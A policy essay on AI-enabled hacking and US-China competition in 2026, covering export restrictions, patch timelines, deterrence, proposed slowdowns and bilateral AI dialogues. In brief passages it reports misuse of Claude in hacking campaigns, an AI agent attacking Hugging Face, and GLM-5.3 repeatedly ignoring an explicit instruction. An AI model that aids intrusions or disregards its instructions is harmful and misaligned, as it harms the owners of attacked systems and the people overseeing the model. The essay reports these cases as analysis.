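Restrictions can be useful even if they only delay a rival. Without them, a hostile state could use the best American model on the day it came out. If they work, the state has to wait until a comparable model appears elsewhere, which in 2026 usually took at least four months. Chinese developers would have trailed anyway, but their lag gives defenders more time only if restrictions keep hostile states from using the American models directly.

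A four-month lead can give a typical organisation time to repair a flaw that a defender finds on a model's first day, before a rival has a model as good. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, counting only those already patched, and the median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to install a fix, for a total of 57 days. Moody's slower figure of 87 days for installation raises the total to 101 days, which is still less than four months. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are an example of what a well-prepared defender can do in that time.

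This is the best reply to both papers. It holds even if Riegler and colleagues are right that restrictions protect only particular products, because a browser, an operating system or a widely used encryption library is worth protecting by itself. It also holds if Commey is right that adversaries can find substitutes faster than most defenders do, as long as the developers of such software finish the repair first and send it to everyone.

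The reply is weaker for organisations that patch slowly or not at all, and for flaws that the first users of a model miss. It also holds only if the restriction works against the attackers who matter most. GTG-1002 used Claude until Anthropic noticed, and a group that buys access through a transfer station does not have to wait. Against such a group, early access gives defenders a chance to start first but does not guarantee them months of safety.

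Defenders were slow to use the time at first, and by late May most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures for how quickly flaws were fixed.

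## September to December 2026: the arguments for racing, restricting and restraint

In the autumn of 2026, officials, contractors and AI companies argued about how the United States should use its lead of a few months. Some wanted it to build much better hacking tools than China's, some wanted tighter control of the strongest models, and some wanted every developer to slow down. Many held more than one of these views.

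### The case for American superiority

The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which ranked American and Chinese models by hacking ability, wants the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch", a large and lasting advantage over its rivals. American law cannot reach foreign developers or recall open-weight models, so the company expects determined adversaries to have capable models whatever the American government does. It concludes that the country "cannot regulate its way to cyber advantage" and has to lead in both attack and defence. It argues that weak defences would leave a country exposed even if its offence were strong, and that relying on defence alone would let the enemy take the initiative.

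Booz Allen stands to gain if the government agrees. In the press release for its report, Booz Allen (2026) also introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for countering AI attackers.

Most of its recommendations are defensive, though. It recommends binding deadlines for power, water and health organisations to prove that they can contain an AI-run intrusion. It would also let trusted AI agents patch exposed systems automatically and give vetted defenders access to the strongest models. The United States could do all this without building new offensive tools. The report's most striking claim of a benefit is also about defence. In Booz Allen's own tests, deception and similar techniques reduced attackers' success by more than 95%. The company was launching a product in this field, so the figure needs outside confirmation, but the report gives no comparable figure for the safety that better offensive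 tools would bring.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has negotiated with China over AI, said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An American lead helps defenders if they get the best model first and use it to find flaws. A Chinese lead would hurt them, because Chinese companies would find many flaws first and have to report them to a ministry that shares them with an intelligence service. That is a good reason not to fall behind. But most of the attackers described earlier used cheap models well behind the frontier, often against neglected systems. A better American model does not stop them unless someone uses it to repair those systems.

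The lead can also help attackers. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

### An AI Force without a stated mission

President Trump announced on 19 September that he was forming an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. He said it would look out for the "bad" aspects of AI. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reports that the force's task was unclear and that a new branch of the armed forces would need approval from Congress. Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (2026) reports that companies and experts quickly began telling officials what the force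 should be.

Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the force as Trump's answer to industry leaders who wanted to slow AI development. In the same post, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing courts could deal with bad uses of AI. The announcement did not commit the force to matching China's hackers or protecting American networks, so it gave little indication of the country's future strength in either. Chinese planners might still take it seriously, since the comparison with the Space Force suggests a military organisation.

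### How the American lead looks from Beijing

Chinese officials were at first sceptical of Mythos, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. By September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's civilian intelligence service, was treating it as a danger. He wrote in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. In Martin's translation, Chen described the new phase as "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

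Chen warned that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws, link them into attack paths and complete complex intrusions automatically. He said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He left out China's own hacking, in which his ministry plays a large part. The first risk he listed, ahead of hacking, was the threat to the Communist Party's political security from rumours and hostile material made with AI, so the article also served a domestic purpose.

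Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Beijing security firm 360, has argued that a weapon like Mythos cannot stay in American hands alone. His company has its own AI agent for finding flaws, so it would benefit if Beijing agreed with him. Booz Allen makes much the same argument from the American side, and it also has something to sell to the government it wants to persuade.

### A security dilemma

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, a rival sees the action as a threat and responds, and both can end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

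AI-enabled hacking probably meets both conditions for now. In a 2026 consultation, experts convened by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that recent advances were likely to favour attackers in the near term. Offence and defence are also hard to tell apart, because a model searches for flaws the same way whether its operator intends to fix them or exploit them.

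Project Glasswing shows how a defensive measure can look threatening. It gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but American intelligence agencies also took part. A Chinese official could reasonably see the project as giving a rival's intelligence services a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software. American officials can see a similar threat in China's 48-hour reporting rule, because new flaws reported under it reach Chen's service.

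The dilemma explains only part of the competition. States hack one another out of fear, but also to gain secrets, technology and influence, which they would want even if they felt safe. Reassurance alone would therefore not end the hacking. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, Trump told reporters that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls the comments unprecedented.

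Restraint could still reduce the part of the competition that comes from fear. A state that finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to the maker gives up the chance to exploit it, and the resulting patch protects its rival's computers too. Chinese users of Firefox benefited when Mozilla fixed the flaws it had found with Mythos Preview. A state that regularly reported flaws would give its rival some evidence of defensive intent, although the rival could never be sure how many others the state had kept secret.

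### What matching a rival's offence achieves

Better offensive tools do not patch a state's own systems. If the United States could break into every government network in China tomorrow, an American hospital with an unpatched server would still be just as easy to break into. Offence can protect a country only indirectly, mainly by finding flaws, gathering intelligence and deterring attacks.

A team looking for ways into Chinese networks will find flaws in products that Americans use too, and can tell the makers about them. But reporting a flaw destroys its value as a weapon, so an offensive service has a reason to keep it secret. The longer it waits, the more likely it is that somebody else finds the same flaw. If a rival has a 5% chance of finding it in any month, the chance over a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If better models raise the monthly chance to 15%, the yearly chance rises to 86%.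 These rates are invented, but they illustrate why keeping flaws secret becomes riskier when several countries search the same software with similar models. A state that mainly wants repairs would do better to give the model to defenders.

The case for gathering intelligence is stronger. An intelligence service inside an attacker's network may learn which organisations the attacker plans to target, and warn them. According to Martin, leaked documents reported earlier in 2026 appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. Such information could help a defender decide where to look first. Gathering it does not require matching all of a rival's abilities, because one well-placed intrusion may be enough. But intrusion also carries a risk, because the target cannot easily tell an intruder gathering defensive intelligence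 from one preparing sabotage, as Ben Buchanan described in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack, either because the attack would probably fail or because the victim would punish it. Only punishment needs offensive power, and it works only if the rival expects it to happen. In a simple model, an attacker holds back if

a × r × c > g

where a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r is the chance that it then retaliates, c is the damage from retaliation, and g is what the attacker gains. Take a gain of 10, possible damage of 50, a 50% chance of identification and a 30% chance of retaliation. The expected punishment is 7.5, so the attack is still worthwhile. Doubling the victim's offensive power could raise the expected punishment to 15 and deter the attack. But raising the chance of identification to 75% would also be enough (11.25),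 and so would defences that halved the attacker's gain to 5. The last two would alarm a rival much less.

The numbers are only illustrative, but real attackers have good reasons to think they are unlikely to be identified. They route traffic through relay networks, and state groups now share frameworks such as ARTEX with criminals. Hugging Face spent days fighting an AI attacker without knowing whose it was. A government that retaliates on weak evidence may punish the wrong country, but waiting for better evidence may make its threat a much weaker deterrent. Governments are especially unlikely to retaliate for espionage, because they do it too.

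The need for secrecy also makes it hard for a state to demonstrate its hacking ability. It can parade missiles and still use them, but a rival can patch any flaw it reveals. AI may ease this problem slightly, since published test results can show that a country has a powerful model without revealing any particular flaw. Chen's article suggests that Beijing noticed such results, but there is no evidence that they made China's services more cautious, and Zhou reacted by demanding an equivalent.

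The group behind QScan, the Chinese scanning platform, operated from May 2018 to June 2026, even though the United States had powerful offensive services throughout that period. According to Lee, the group broke into Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024, and its targets included NASA and the Senate. Fear of retaliation evidently did little to deter everyday espionage. It may still have prevented sabotage, but one case cannot show which attacks Chinese leaders considered and rejected.

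### Restricting models, alone or together

Supporters of restriction want to deny hostile services the best tools and give defenders time. Booz Allen partly agrees, since it wants the government to protect the most advanced models and keep adversaries from using the models' most dangerous abilities. Restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has shown by how much.

They also do diplomatic harm. In the same article, Chen criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", called AI an "international public good" and presented China as the open alternative for poorer countries. A foreign government that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June might find that alternative attractive even if it distrusts Beijing.

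In May Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Both countries have an interest in this restriction, because criminals and lone hackers attack Chinese systems too. The operator in Zhuhai, for example, directed his agent at targets inside China.

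The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a serious protocol would require Beijing to delay or stop the release of some weights. It already has some of the legal powers to do this, since China requires public-facing AI services to pass a security review and register before launch. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese company can wait, though most organisations need more than two weeks to patch. Beijing would be giving up part of a strategy that spreads Chinese technology abroad, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

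### Slowing everyone down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon said his company would also welcome a slower pace, so that capabilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", ABC News reported. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, so the proposal mainly addressed the risk of losing control of AI, and only partly the risk of states using it to hack.

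In November, Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but opposed a general pause.

Hacking ability is largely a by-product of general ability, so slower general progress should also slow progress in hacking. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a three-month delay would leave it about 36% shorter on any given date than it would otherwise have been (1 − 2^(−3/4.7)), and a two-month delay about 26% shorter. Neither delay would affect the cheap models that attackers already have.

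Opponents reply that China would not wait. Lee reports that they fear a voluntary slowdown would affect competition with China. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The objection has some force because Chinese models are only four to seven months behind. If China did not slow down, a 90-day wait could cut the American lead to between one and four months, and a second could eliminate it if the four-month estimate is right.

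That is close to the worst case, however. American developers could keep working with their older models during the wait, so progress would not stop completely. Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would also wait longer for better answers to copy. If insiders' forecasts are right, the new chip rule could add about three months to a Chinese company's average lag, enough to offset one 90-day wait. Amodei's proposal is therefore less risky with effective chip controls or a Chinese commitment than without either.

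The wait would not automatically help defenders either. It would limit the use of a model to build its successor, but someone would still have to give defenders the model and repair the flaws they found. If this work started on the first day, a 90-day wait would cover the 57 days estimated earlier for a typical repair, while a 60-day wait would leave only three days to spare.

As a leading company, Anthropic may find new rules easier to bear than a smaller competitor would, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". That is a reason to examine who would pay for the tests and who could appeal against a decision, but it does not show that a pause would be useless.

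### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any limit on their own hacking. DigiChina attributes some of the momentum before the May summit to the limited release of Mythos, which had turned a vague discussion of AI risk into one about software flaws. A few days after the summit, China confirmed that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue.

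In September Trump and Xi agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, and to a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

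The channel could be useful after an accident. If a Chinese company's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Beijing could have used the channel to tell Washington and pass on the agents' logs, much as OpenAI shared stolen credentials with the victim. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe Beijing, because a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Technical evidence that the victim could check would help more than a denial.

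On 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could help each side recognise a dangerous model, but detailed hacking tests can also show a rival what the other country's models can do and where its defences fail.

Nine days later, at a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

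That rule would have little effect on the hacking described here. Espionage is not usually a major military operation, and the GTG-1002 campaign would probably have complied anyway, because people chose its targets and approved its break-ins. The rule might matter more for an attack on a power grid, if both governments accepted that such an attack was a major military operation.

A rule about targets would be easier to check than a limit on models' abilities. If governments agreed not to disrupt hospitals or water systems, for example, a victim would at least know that someone had broken the agreement, though the victim would still have to find out who. Xi and Barack Obama agreed in 2015 on a similar rule against hacking to steal trade secrets for their countries' companies, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at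 the G20 summit in Miami.

### States without a frontier developer

Most countries cannot join the race. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of developing a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a state that can just afford to match the leaders today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski also estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such models.

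Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining several more modest measures. They also include long-term investment in skilled people, which all the others need.

| Option | What a state gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Use of the best closed models | The supplier's government breaks its promise in a crisis |
| Local hosting | Control over the computers and the data | The state still depends on others for models and chips |
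| Open-weight models | A model that nobody can take back | The best ones are Chinese, and an old copy falls behind |
| Pooled regional capacity | Shared costs and specialists | Members disagree over who may use it first |
| Basic security | Protection that does not depend on any model | Attackers use a flaw that nobody knows about |

A useful access guarantee would have to address the problems with the June directive. It could, for instance, require notice before a shutdown and exempt hospitals, power companies and national security centres. But no court could force Washington to honour the guarantee during a serious dispute, so a state would also need a model it could run itself.

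A national cyber agency that hosts an open-weight model locally could keep sensitive logs on its own systems and continue working if an American service went offline. Running Kimi K3 takes dozens of advanced chips, which would be expensive for a school but which many of these agencies can afford. Woodward and Rogoyski find this fallback more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed politically. A government that relies on a Chinese model may face pressure from Washington, and the Chinese developer could decide not to publish its next one. The agency should also restrict what the model can access, since Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored an explicit instruction.

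Small neighbouring states could reduce their costs by pooling resources, but they would probably gain more from a shared centre that tests models and helps repair systems than from jointly training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can learn to contain AI systems on its own networks without owning a frontier model.

Basic security is the most urgent of these measures for most states, because ordinary failures still account for most successful intrusions and states can fix them without anyone's permission. Expertise may also give a state bargaining power. British companies do not lead in building frontier models, but Britain's AISI has tested the strongest American ones with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.
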